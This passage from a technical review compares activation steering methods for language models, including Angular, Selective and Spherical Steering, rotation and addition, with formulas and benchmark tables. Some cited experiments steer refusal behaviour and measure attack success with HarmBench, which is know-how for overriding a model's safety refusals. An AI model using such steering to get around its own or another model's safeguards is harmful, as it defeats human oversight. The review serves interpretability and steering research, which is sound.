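At 0 degrees the rotated activation equals rs, which keeps only the original activation's length. At 270 degrees it equals −rv, which reverses the entire remainder. Incoherent text is unsurprising at either setting. Near 90 degrees the rotation amounts to norm-preserving ablation, which barely changes an activation with a small concept score, so it makes sense that benchmark scores recovered there. A fairer test would compare the planes when the whole activation turns by the same angle in each, or when the concept scores are equal.

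Some later descriptions of Angular Steering do not clearly distinguish the two planes. *ORBIT*, for example, describes the method as rotating in the plane of the concept direction and the activation's remainder. Results published under the name Angular Steering may therefore come from rotations of very different sizes. *ORBIT* also notes that the method handles one attribute at a time, and extends rotation to several.

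### Weaker results in later tests

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, found that Angular Steering preserved benchmark accuracy but often failed to change behaviour. On Gemma 2 9B, it succeeded on fewer than 10 percent of the test instructions. Activation addition succeeded on 30 to 40 percent, but benchmark performance fell by 10 to 20 percent. They attribute Angular Steering's weak control to the fixed plane, which makes it hard to reach a chosen cosine with the concept. This agrees with the limit derived above, that no angle can raise an activation's concept score past p.

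Sycophancy was also hard to control with Angular Steering. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three datasets. At its most effective setting, Angular Steering reduced sycophantic answers by an average of 2.0 points, while addition reduced them by 13.2. When the goal was to increase sycophantic answers, Angular Steering raised them by 13.2 points and addition by 11.4. Changing the angle had almost no effect in Llama, and opposite angles produced similar results in Gemma.

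Chen and colleagues also report an average rank correlation of −0.29 between the angle and the intended behaviour, where +1 would mean that the behaviour always increased with the angle. This measure suits a coefficient better than an angle, because a behaviour that rises smoothly over half the circle and falls over the other half has a rank correlation near zero over the full circle. The small reduction in sycophancy is therefore better evidence of weak control than the correlation. Neither result rules out better control with steering at every layer, because Chen and colleagues steered at only one layer per model, whereas Vu and Nguyen steer before every attention and MLP block.

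### Selective Steering: rotating only some layers

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo keep the same kind of plane but rotate by an offset instead of to a target, and only at selected layers. At each layer, they project the mean activation with the concept and the mean activation without it onto b₁, and they rotate there only if the two projections have opposite signs.

Suppose the two groups' means project to +2 and −1 at one layer, and to +6 and +1 at another. The rule selects only the first layer, although the gap is wider at the second. The selection therefore depends on where the groups lie relative to zero, not on how well the layer separates them. Position relative to zero may matter for rotation because a half-turn sends +2 to −2, on the same side of zero as the other group's mean, but sends +6 to −6, where neither group normally lies.

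Dang and Ngo compared Selective Steering with the standard and adaptive versions of Angular Steering in the same eight models as their ablation test, using each method's most effective angle. Their headline result, a success rate 5.5 times as high, comes from a single model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where Selective Steering reached 74.0 percent and the standard version 13.5 percent. The adaptive version reached 39.4 percent on that model. Selective Steering beat the adaptive version by 14 points in Qwen 2.5 3B and 9 points in Gemma 2 2B. In the other five models, it tied or led by at most 3 points.

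The benefit for general abilities is easier to see. These are average scores on the five benchmarks from the ablation test, again at each method's most effective angle:

| Model | Unsteered | Standard | Adaptive | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 50.0% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.6% | 8.2% | 35.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.2% | 62.6% | 68.4% | 73.6% |
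| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.4% | 0.2% | 59.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 59.2% | 14.0% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 0.2% | 20.0% | 58.0% |

Selective Steering stayed within 1.6 points of the unsteered average in all seven models. In the eighth, Gemma 2 9B, the adaptive version matched the unsteered average of 77.4 percent, and Selective Steering matched the unsteered scores on at least four of the five benchmarks. Selective Steering's advantage over the adaptive version is therefore clearest in Gemma 2 2B and the two larger Qwen models.

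Text quality followed a similar pattern. Dang and Ngo counted how often runs of four words or tokens repeated, averaging over all the angles they tried. In Gemma 2 2B, the repeated share was 82 percent with the standard version, 42 percent with the adaptive version and 2 percent with Selective Steering. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures were 27, 18 and 2 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, Selective Steering had the highest repetition, at 11 percent.

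Reported perplexity never exceeded 2.0 at any angle with Selective Steering, but it often did with the other versions, especially in small models. The repetition figures are better evidence, because repetitive text can have very low perplexity.

Tests of the standard version on Gemma 2 9B conflict. Vu and Nguyen's original study found coherent text at every angle, but Dang and Ngo found 99 percent repetition and scores of zero on all five benchmarks. Results for the adaptive version on the same model also vary. Dang and Ngo's version succeeded on 67 percent of instructions, while Nguyen and colleagues got less than 10 percent from Angular Steering. Vu and Nguyen deliberately did not steer at Gemma 2's extra normalization steps, so one guess is that a difference in where each group applied the rotation could matter.

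### Does the choice of layers matter?

To test their layer rule, Dang and Ngo applied the same offset rotation at different sets of layers. These are the success rates:

| Layers rotated | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Early half | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Late half | 3.8% | 0% | 24.0% |
| All | 30.8% | 54.8% | 27.9% |
| Opposite-sign projections | 74.0% | 84.6% | 68.3% |

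Rotating fewer layers is not enough by itself, since rotating a random half of them had almost no effect. If the rotation changes only normalized copies of the stream, as in Vu and Nguyen's version, every unselected block still receives the unrotated stream. That may be why steering only some of the useful layers had so little effect.

The test is biased toward the opposite-sign rule, because Dang and Ngo chose the angle that worked best with that rule and used it for every condition. Rotating all layers, or only the late half, might have worked better at another angle. Still, the rule beat rotating every layer by 30 to 43 points, so the choice of layers probably matters.

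Preserving length did not protect the models from the effects of rotation at unsuitable layers. Offset rotation preserves length exactly, but the text became repetitive and ungrammatical when Dang and Ngo applied it at every layer.

### The claim that Angular Steering changes length

Dang and Ngo give a different but incorrect explanation for the original method's failures. They state that its target-angle formula changes the length of activations, that the changes accumulate across layers, and that the resulting distortion makes small models collapse.

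A three-entry example is enough to check it. Let the first two entries form the steering plane and rotate (1, 2, 3) to angle 0. The part in the plane, (1, 2), has length √5, so the formula gives (√5, 0, 3). The squared lengths are

1² + 2² + 3² = 14

(√5)² + 0² + 3² = 14

The formula always preserves a vector's length because it leaves the part outside the plane unchanged and replaces the part inside with another vector of equal length in the same plane. The two parts are at right angles before and after, so the total length is the same by the Pythagorean theorem.

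Dang and Ngo's proof goes wrong at its last step. They set θ to 0 and correctly show that the formula generally returns a different vector from the one it received. They then infer that the length must have changed, but different vectors can have the same length, as (3, 4) and (5, 0) do. They also treat θ = 0 as an instruction to do nothing. That would be correct if the formula rotated the vector by θ, but it rotates the in-plane part to the angle θ, so θ = 0 points that part along b₁. Nguyen and colleagues likewise describe Angular Steering as keeping the activation's full length.

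The experiment meant to isolate the effect of length has the same problem. At the opposite-sign layers, Dang and Ngo compared their offset formula with the target-angle formula at the same setting in degrees. The offset formula succeeded on 74.0, 84.6 and 68.3 percent of instructions in the three models above, and the target-angle formula on 2.9, 0 and 1.9 percent. Both formulas preserve length, so this difference does not support their conclusion that preserving length is essential. The two formulas also rotate an activation by different amounts at the same setting. If an activation starts at 50 degrees in the plane, a setting of 90 degrees moves it to 140 degrees under the offset formula and to 90 degrees under the target-angle formula.

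They had also tuned the setting for the offset formula. The adaptive version of Angular Steering uses the target-angle formula, and at its own best setting it succeeded on 39.4, 70.2 and 67.3 percent of instructions in the same models. That version is an imperfect substitute because it rotated at every layer and only when the component along b₁ was positive, but its results show that the near-zero results are not inherent in the formula. An experiment that tuned the angle separately for each formula could show whether offsets work better than targets. Comparing these two formulas cannot measure the effect of preserving length.

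### Comparisons with addition

Vu and Nguyen found that addition and adaptive rotation controlled refusal equally well when each used its best setting. In each of the six models, both methods had the same success rate on HarmBench, an automatic classifier of harmful answers, with rates ranging from 62.5 to 87.5 percent across models. The methods' results differed on a second classifier in only two models, by one or two answers out of 104. In this comparison, both methods changed each activation within the plane through it and the concept direction, so the tie is unsurprising and doesn't test the fixed plane. Vu and Nguyen emphasize that addition took more effort to tune, because it needed an unbounded coefficient for each layer, while rotation needed only one angle.

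Dang and Ngo's comparison is harder to trust. In their main control results, activation addition and standard Angular Steering have identical scores to four decimal places on all four measures in all eight models. Their benchmark scores are also identical in six of the eight. Even equally effective methods would rarely tie exactly, so the 32 ties in the control results suggest that the two rows came from the same outputs or that the addition baseline was really a rotation. The scores in the addition row, including zeros for Gemma on every benchmark but one, are therefore not reliable evidence against activation addition.

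## How does rotation along the shortest arc toward a concept work?

Spherical Steering (You et al., ICML 2026) turns the whole activation along the great-circle arc toward the concept direction. An activation that follows the arc to the end has a concept score of 1. Rotation in a fixed plane moves only the part of an activation that lies in that plane, which limits how strongly the activation can express a concept. An earlier method used almost the same geometry as Spherical Steering but needed a trained network to choose the angle.

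### Householder Pseudo-Rotation

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, tried to turn activations that lead to false answers into activations that lead to true ones. At each layer they edit, the method works in three steps:

1. A linear probe classifies the activation as belonging to a correct or an incorrect answer. The probe has no constant term, so the boundary between the two classes is a hyperplane through the origin.
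2. If the activation is on the correct side, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise it computes the activation's mirror image across the hyperplane.
3. A small network predicts an angle between 0 and 180 degrees, and the method turns the activation by that angle, toward the mirror image and beyond it if necessary.

If w is the unit vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, the mirror image of h is h − 2(w·h)w. This subtracts twice what directional ablation would, so the component along w changes sign and everything else stays the same. In the two-entry drawing, with w pointing east, (−3, 4) reflects to (3, 4), which is 73.7 degrees away. If the network predicts 90 degrees, the activation ends at (4, 3). The activation stays in the plane through h and w throughout, as it does in activation addition.

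Editing five layers with Householder Pseudo-Rotation raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's single-answer questions from 29.6 to 51.8 percent in Llama 2 7B and from 36.4 to 52.3 percent in Llama 3 8B. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, reached 33.7 and 39.9 percent. In Mistral 7B, Householder Pseudo-Rotation gained only 0.7 points, well within the standard error of 2.5.

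The trained angle was essential, because reflection alone left all three models within half a point of their original accuracy. Reflection only slightly turns an activation that is close to the hyperplane (5.7 degrees for a score of −0.05 along w), which may be why it had so little effect.

Householder Pseudo-Rotation raised Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.71 to 13.72. ITI raised it to 14.2 at its recommended strength and to 133.7 at about three times that strength. But Householder Pseudo-Rotation skips every activation that the probe places on the correct side, and its network can predict a small angle for the rest. The small increase in perplexity may therefore mean that the method hardly edited ordinary text.

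### Moving a fraction of the way along the arc

Spherical Steering requires no training. You and colleagues compute the concept direction s by the usual difference of means, from activations at the last token of correct and incorrect answers, and call it the truthful direction. The opposite direction, −s, stands for false answers. As the model generates each token, the method edits the residual stream at the chosen layers:

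1. Divide the activation h by its length r to get a unit vector u.
2. Measure the angle to the concept direction, θ = arccos(s·u).
3. Move u a fraction t of the way along the arc toward s.
4. Multiply the result by r to restore the original length.

The third step uses spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, a formula from computer animation:

u′ = [sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ] u + [sin(tθ)/sin θ] s

Suppose the activation has length 10 and is at right angles to s, and let t = 0.25. A quarter of 90 degrees is 22.5 degrees, and sin 90° = 1, so

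u′ = sin(67.5°) u + sin(22.5°) s = 0.924u + 0.383s

The squares of 0.924 and 0.383 add up to 1, so u′ still has length 1. Multiplying by 10 gives 9.24u + 3.83s, an activation of length 10 whose concept score has risen from 0 to 0.38. The straight-line mixture 0.75u + 0.25s would have length 0.79 and would turn only 18.4 degrees. Slerp keeps the length constant and rotates by an angle proportional to t.

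Because t is a fraction of the angle between the activation and the concept, activations further from the concept turn more. At t = 0.5, an activation at 120 degrees turns by 60 and one at 60 degrees turns by 30. Adding a vector along s that is as long as the activation also halves the angle, so rotating with t = 0.5 gives the same result as that addition followed by rescaling to the original length. At t = 1, every activation points exactly along s.

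The formula fails at exactly 180 degrees, where sin θ is zero and every great-circle route to s is equally short. An activation is very unlikely to point exactly opposite s.

### How the gate sets t

You et al. normally vary t by token, using a confidence gate that computes t from a, the cosine between the activation and the unwanted direction −s. This cosine is the concept score with its sign reversed.

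The gate borrows its form from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions on a sphere. In that distribution, the likelihood of a direction is proportional to e raised to the power k times its cosine with the centre. The number k, called the concentration, controls how tightly directions cluster there. With one distribution centred on s and another on −s, the relative weights of the two are

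p_wanted = e^(−ka)/(e^(ka) + e^(−ka))

p_unwanted = e^(ka)/(e^(ka) + e^(−ka))

The gate's signal δ is the second minus the first:

δ = (e^(ka) − e^(−ka))/(e^(ka) + e^(−ka)) = tanh(ka)

The last step is the definition of the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from −1 to 1 as its input increases. With a = 0.05 and k = 20, the value that You and colleagues suggest, the signal is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76.

Two more settings convert the signal into a rotation. If δ is at or below a threshold β, then t = 0 and the activation stays as it is. Above the threshold,

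t = t_max(δ − β)/(1 − β)

where t_max is the largest fraction of the arc that the method may cover. These are the results for k = 20, β = 0.3 and t_max = 0.8:

| Concept score before | Gate signal δ | Fraction t | Turn | Concept score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.76 | 0 | 0° | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° | 0 |
| −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 8.3° | 0.13 |
| −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 49.0° | 0.72 |
| −0.10 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 72.7° | 0.92 |

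The gate behaves almost like a switch. An activation with a score of 0 stays in place, while one with a score of −0.10, less than 6 degrees further from the concept, turns by 73 degrees. The steering also reverses their order, so the activation that leaned further toward false answers ends up closer to the truthful direction.

The "confidence" signal depends only on the cosine and is neutral when the cosine is zero, so a signal of 0.76 does not mean that the model's answer has a 76 percent chance of being false. As with ablation, zero may not lie between the values for correct and incorrect answers. If activations for correct answers typically had a = 0.25 and those for incorrect answers a = 0.30, then at k = 20 both signals would exceed 0.999 and the gate would treat the groups alike. Changing k never changes the order in which the gate ranks activations, so You and colleagues argue that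 k matters little. But when the signal saturates, the differences in t become negligible.

Dalili and colleagues also object that an activation can point toward the unwanted direction even when the prompt has little in common with the examples used to find that direction. A gate based on alignment alone could then apply strong truthfulness steering to an unrelated question. Their method therefore also checks how close the activation is to those examples.

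### Results on TruthfulQA

You et al. compared Spherical Steering with four alternatives on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Two of them, CAA and ITI, add vectors to the activations. SADI-HEAD rescales individual activation entries at attention heads by amounts that depend on the input. The fourth puts five worked examples in the prompt and leaves the activations unchanged.

The multiple-choice score averages three measures: how often the best correct answer is more probable than every incorrect one, the total probability of the correct answers, and the share of correct answers that are more probable than the most probable incorrect one. The generation score uses answers the model writes itself. It is the share that one judge model rates truthful multiplied by the share that another rates informative.

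| Method | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: multiple choice | Generation | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct: multiple choice | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2% | 48.2% | 39.2% | 74.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 42.1% | 38.9% | 46.3% | 76.9% |
| ITI | 42.0% | 40.3% | 43.1% | 67.8% |
| CAA | 40.5% | 49.7% | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| SADI-HEAD | 41.7% | 51.2% | 41.7% | 69.1% |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2% | 54.6% | 51.6% | 77.8% |

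In multiple choice, Spherical Steering beat the best alternative by 11.1 points on Llama and 5.3 on Qwen, where the best alternative was the prompt with examples. Its lead in generation was smaller, at 3.4 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. With 817 questions, the 0.9-point lead could easily be chance.

You et al. write that ITI and CAA "consistently degrade" the generation score. Both did on Qwen, but on Llama CAA raised it by 1.4 points, and SADI-HEAD, which the paper also groups with the additive methods, raised it by 2.9. The pattern was the same on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where CAA and SADI-HEAD raised the score slightly, from 36.2 percent to 39.0 and 37.1 percent respectively, and only ITI lowered it. Spherical Steering raised that model's generation score much more, to 54.0 percent, and its multiple-choice score from 32.1 to 41.5.

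Different changes in behaviour can produce the same generation score. The prompt instructs the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, which is truthful but uninformative. In the instruction-tuned Llama, Spherical Steering left the truthful rate almost unchanged (82.3 percent before and 82.1 after) and raised the informative rate from 58.6 to 66.6 percent, so the score improved because the model answered more often. On Qwen, the truthful rate rose from 83.7 to 88.0 percent and the informative rate hardly changed. CAA made Qwen truthful 99.0 percent of the time but informative only 68.6 percent, so its lower score was due to caution rather than incoherent text.

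In one of their examples, the models were asked for great investments with no risk at all. The model steered by addition had no comment, while the model steered by rotation explained that no such investments exist. But rotation did not always produce sound answers. When asked about watching a pot of water, a model with three steered layers said that the water "will not boil if you don't watch it", then contradicted itself.

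Rotation can also be combined with worked examples, with mixed results. Adding five examples to the prompt raised Spherical Steering's single-best-answer accuracy on the instruction-tuned Llama from 50.0 to 52.4 percent. The Spherical Steering paper describes the two methods as complementary because the generation score was 38.9 percent with examples alone and 42.8 with both. But rotation alone scored 54.6, so adding the examples lowered the score by almost 12 points.

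### Other benchmarks

On Llama, You and colleagues also tested Spherical Steering on five multiple-choice benchmarks besides TruthfulQA. It scored 95.0 percent on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and 89.1 percent on StoryCloze, which asks for the sensible ending to a story. These scores were 11.0 and 10.1 points above the best alternative, respectively. The StoryCloze result is more reliable because it comes from 1,511 questions, while COPA has only 100.

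On the other three tests, which cover general knowledge, reading comprehension and filling in blanks, it led by at most 1.4 points. Leads that small could be due to chance on tests with 800 to about 3,300 questions. The large gains are therefore specific to certain tasks.

You et al. set aside training examples from each benchmark, so the steering direction on COPA or StoryCloze presumably separates right from wrong answers to that kind of question. These results therefore don't show that a direction for truthfulness improves reasoning in general.

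### Do rotated activations stay more varied?

You et al. offer two pieces of evidence that preserving length explains the gains. One is that in Llama, correct and incorrect answers had average activation lengths within 1 percent of each other at every layer. This agrees with the probing results described earlier, but it doesn't show that changing the length does harm.

The other piece is an analysis of effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of activations effectively uses. It is calculated from the singular values of a matrix of stacked activations, which measure how far the activations extend along each of several perpendicular directions. In the usual definition, four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one becomes ten times as large as the others, the effective rank drops to 2.2 because that direction dominates. A large drop suggests that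 steering has made different tokens' activations more alike.

They steered layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Llama with CAA and with rotation, using ten strengths for each. When both methods had lowered the effective rank by about 50, rotation's multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher. As the strength increased, the generation score stayed flat or fell with CAA but improved over a broad range with rotation.

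This is good evidence that rotation got more accuracy for a given drop in effective rank, but weaker evidence that addition destroys information. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the differences between them intact, since the vector cancels when one is subtracted from another. It can still lower the effective rank at that layer by giving all the activations a large shared component. Rotation shrinks the remainder of each activation and, at t = 1, removes it. Equal drops in effective rank can therefore reflect different kinds of change, and they do not guarantee equal concept scores.

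The gate may have affected the results even though the analysis was meant to exclude it. You et al. report disabling it by setting β to 0.999, but by their formula this would block nearly all steering, so they probably meant −0.999. Even that value removes only the cut-off. As β approaches −1, the formula becomes t = t_max × p_unwanted, which still depends on alignment. With k = 20, an activation with a = 0.05 would move 88 percent of the maximum fraction, and one with a = −0.05 would move only 12 percent.

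### What happens without the gate, or with more layers?

A separate test on Qwen compared gated rotation at β = 0.3 with a version that applied the same t to every token. Rotation without the gate still beat the additive methods. Its multiple-choice accuracy peaked at t = 0.7, while the gated version peaked at a t_max of 0.8 and stayed high over a wider range of strengths. The gate mattered more for generation, where the ungated score fell sharply beyond t = 0.6 and the gated score remained stable even at full strength.

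The gate did not give the same protection in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. You and colleagues raised t_max at layer 24 with β fixed at −0.05:

| t_max | Best-answer accuracy | Truthful | Informative | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
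| 0.7 | 41.6% | 86.1% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

At full strength, 97 percent of the answers were truthful but only 12 percent were informative, even though the length was kept constant. With these settings and k = 20, an activation with a score of −0.10 would move 97 percent of the way to s. The remainder would be only about 6 percent as long as the whole activation, so little of what distinguished that token from others would survive.

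As in the ablation tests, multiple-choice accuracy missed the damage: it kept rising while the written answers became useless.

The number of steered layers had an even larger effect on generation. In the instruction-tuned Llama, You and colleagues found:

| Layers steered | Best-answer accuracy | Informative | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 62.9% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 47.6% | 90.3% | 73.9% |
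| 3 | 47.1% | 92.7% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 41.4% | 84.0% | 70.6% |
| 5 | 41.4% | 83.4% | 70.1% |

Steering a second layer raised the generation score by almost 22 points, nearly all because the answers were more informative. The paper suggests that later layers have more influence on how a model phrases and develops an answer than on which answer it prefers. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, because it varied the number of layers as well as their depth.

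### How much of the gain comes from rotation?

Besides preserving length, Spherical Steering differs from CAA by selecting which tokens to steer, rotating each one by a different amount, and having its own settings for strength, threshold and layer. You et al. tuned every method separately on the same data splits, which makes the comparison fairer but does not isolate the effect of any one difference.

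The test without the gate is the best evidence that rotation itself helps. Rotation still outperformed the additive methods on Qwen, so the gate can't account for the whole multiple-choice gain. But the turns were large. At t = 0.7, where ungated accuracy peaked, an activation perpendicular to s turns by 63 degrees, which addition can match only by more than doubling the activation's length. Rotation may have done better because it preserved length, or because it turned activations further than the additive methods did at their chosen settings. Separating these explanations requires comparing the methods at equal concept scores, as Aparin and Gaintseva did in their ungated comparison. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, a summary of that work, attributes the earlier gains to rotation "together with a few additional tricks".

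Choosing what to steer can also help additive steering, which involves no rotation. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) describes an additive method that monitors the text as the model writes and intervenes only if it detects the unwanted behaviour. In its TruthfulQA ablation, applying one fixed strength throughout scored 76.1, 38.3 and 57.2 percent on three measures. The full method without its adaptive strength scored 82.1, 43.0 and 62.1 percent. The difference of about 5 to 6 points appears to come from leaving some answers unsteered.

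You et al. did not test CAA with their gate. Their multi-layer test also did not include an additive method, although the gain from a second layer was more than four times Spherical Steering's 5.0-point lead over CAA in generation on Llama. Spherical Steering's results also depend on its settings. Its best-answer accuracy on the same Llama model was 50.0 percent in the main comparison and at most 47.6 percent in the layer test.

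The clearest experiment would test addition and rotation with and without the same gate, at the same layers and with matched concept scores. Later work has done parts of this. In *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a different gate to both addition and rotation in models that take images as well as text. They attribute robustness in larger models to rotation, and selectivity to the gate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reran Spherical Steering only with its gate, so it cannot separate the effect of rotation from that of the gate.

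## What happens to fluency and control when steering is strong?

Aparin and Gaintseva compared steering by addition and by rotation on the same models, at equal concept scores and without a gate. Whether an activation kept its length made little difference to fluency when steering was weak. Under strong steering, rotation at fixed length reduced fluency much more than addition did, and making the rotated activation 20 percent longer restored some of the lost fluency.

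### Six ways to turn an activation toward a concept

All six methods in the study move an activation within the plane that contains it and the concept direction. They differ in whether they keep the activation's length and whether they give every token the same concept score.

| Method | Keeps length? | Same score for every token? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition (ordinary CAA) | No | No | One coefficient α |
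| Renormalized addition | Yes | No | One coefficient α |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Yes | No | One angle |
| Matched addition | No | Yes | Target score |
| Strict rotation | Yes | Yes | Target score |
| Scaled rotation | No | Yes | Target score and length multiplier β |

Renormalized addition adds the vector and then restores the activation's original length. Matched addition computes a separate α for each token with the formula given earlier. Strict rotation is the study's version of Spherical Steering, which turns each activation along the arc until it reaches the target score. Scaled rotation does the same and then multiplies the length by β, so it is the same as strict rotation when β = 1.

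For the three methods that use one setting for all tokens, Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the coefficient or angle that brought the average score to the target.

### How the comparison worked

The study used the same seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, as the measurements of activation length. In each model, Aparin and Gaintseva edited the residual stream at a single layer, 75 percent of the way through (layer 60 in Llama 3.1 70B). They edited every token position during generation, with target scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All methods used the same concept direction, a difference of means over 256 pairs of texts.

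The measure of control depended on the dataset. On TruthfulQA, the model had to pick the correct answer from several options. On the film reviews in SST-2 and IMDB, the measure was how often the steered model continued a text positively. On CivilComments, it was how often a classifier labeled the continuation non-toxic.

They measured fluency with the perplexity ratio described earlier, computed on 200 Wikipedia passages from the WikiText-103 collection. They tested general knowledge with 300 questions from MMLU.

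This kind of perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts ordinary text, not how well it writes. A model steered toward positive sentiment may assign a lower probability to a neutral encyclopedia article even if its own sentences are fluent, so a small increase in perplexity could reflect only a change of tone. The task measures can instead understate the damage, because garbled text can pass as non-toxic.

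### Restoring length after a fixed addition

Fixed addition and renormalized addition give each activation the same direction and differ only in its length. Restoring the length didn't help, since task results and perplexity were close for the two methods at most target scores. This suggests that lengthening isn't the main reason that addition damages text.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) describe the result more negatively in a blog post about the study, saying that renormalization worsens generation quality. In the paper, the gaps on individual datasets are mostly small. Neither the post nor the paper supports the idea that restoring the activation's length makes ordinary addition safer.

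*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) seems to contradict this, but its result is weak evidence about the effect of restoring length because it combined several fluency safeguards. With them switched on, perplexity fell from about 82 to 30 and repetition dropped to roughly a third. The safeguards restored the activation's length, but they also limited its component along the steering vector and penalized repeated text. Limiting that component caps the strength of the steering, which could reduce perplexity by itself.

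### Equal turns for every token did more damage

Renormalized addition and fixed-angle rotation both keep the activation's length exactly, but at high average scores, fixed-angle rotation raised perplexity much more. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that keeping the length is not enough to protect fluency, and that the distribution of scores across tokens also matters.

The earlier example with four activations shows how the distributions can differ. A 45-degree rotation raised a score of 0.5 to 0.97, while addition raised it to 0.87. The remainder was 26 percent as long as the activation after rotation and 50 percent as long after addition. If damage rises steeply with the score, a few tokens that turn too far can add more damage than the others avoid.

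The first-token outliers may also contribute. Adding a vector with a fixed coefficient barely turns an activation hundreds of times longer than the rest, while rotating by a fixed angle turns it as much as any other. If the edit covered the first token of each Wikipedia passage, rotation could have disturbed the position that many attention heads attend to by default. Breaking down the perplexity by token position would test this.

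The two methods may also have differed in strength on the Wikipedia passages. Aparin and Gaintseva matched the average scores on activations from the evaluation data. A coefficient that produces an average of 0.7 there will produce a lower average on text whose activations have larger norms. A fixed angle would keep its full strength because it does not depend on the norm.

### Addition and rotation at the same score

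Comparing matched addition with strict rotation avoids these problems, because both methods turn every token to exactly the same direction and the results differ only in length.

At low target scores, the two methods gave similar results on all three kinds of measure. At high scores, strict rotation greatly increased perplexity and substantially lowered MMLU accuracy, while matched addition usually worsened both much less. The two methods' task results were similar on average but varied between models and datasets.

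Rotation had an advantage in control. According to the blog post, it beat matched addition on the steering tasks at low scores. In the paper's comparison of five methods (all except scaled rotation), strict rotation had the best task result at a target of 0.5. Matched addition gave somewhat less control but had the most stable fluency.

The harm from strict rotation is hard to reconcile with the small effect of renormalizing a fixed addition. Both comparisons change only the length, and an addition strong enough to reach an average score of 0.7 should lengthen activations considerably. Calibration may again be the reason. If fixed addition reached lower scores on the Wikipedia passages than on the evaluation data, it also lengthened activations less there, and renormalization had less to undo. Alternatively, the effect of length may depend on which tokens turn the most. Measuring the scores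 and lengths on the Wikipedia passages would help decide between these explanations.

### What happens when only the length changes?

Scaled rotation gives a more direct test of length. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the target score fixed and multiplied the rotated activation's length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. These are the average perplexity ratios, where 1 means no change from the unsteered model:

| Target score | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
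|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a score of 0.7, lengthening the activation by 20 percent cut the average ratio by 45 percent, from 151.8 to 83.5, while shortening it by 10 percent raised the ratio to 262.5. At a score of 0.5, the same lengthening cut the ratio by only 22 percent, and at 0.1 it raised the ratio slightly.

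A few extreme cases can dominate an average of such large ratios, so it helps to know how often each length gave the lowest perplexity. At 0.7, β = 1.2 won all 70 comparisons. At 0.5 it won 62 and strict rotation won none. At 0.3 it won 40, compared with 15 for β = 1.1, 10 for strict rotation and 5 for β = 0.9. At 0.1 the order reversed, and the two shorter lengths won 51 of the 70. (Seven models, four datasets and two data splits would give 56 comparisons, and the paper does not explain the larger total.)

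A ratio of 83.5 is still very bad. It would raise a normal perplexity of 10 on these passages to 835. Lengthening reduced the damage, but a score of 0.7 was still unusable on average.

The change in length had less effect on the tasks. These are the average improvements over no steering, in percentage points:

| Target score | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.03 | +1.59 | +1.15 | +0.84 |
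| 0.3 | +6.53 | +6.03 | +6.20 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | +6.65 | +6.72 | +7.10 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | +2.34 | +3.45 | +3.94 | +4.83 |

Results varied by at most 2.5 points across the four lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore describe length as a control for stability and angle as the control for the concept. This fits the middle rows, but 2.5 points is a large share of the improvement at the other scores. With β = 1.2, the gain was twice as large as with β = 0.9 at a score of 0.7, but less than half as large at 0.1.

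In the task results, stronger steering eventually stopped being worthwhile. With strict rotation, a score of 0.3 gave an improvement of 6.03 points at a perplexity ratio of 1.71. A score of 0.5 gave the largest improvement, 6.72 points, but raised the ratio to 7.98. At 0.7, about half of the improvement disappeared, so steering this strong weakens control as well as damaging fluency.

Llama 3.1 70B was more sensitive than the average model at scores of 0.3 and above:

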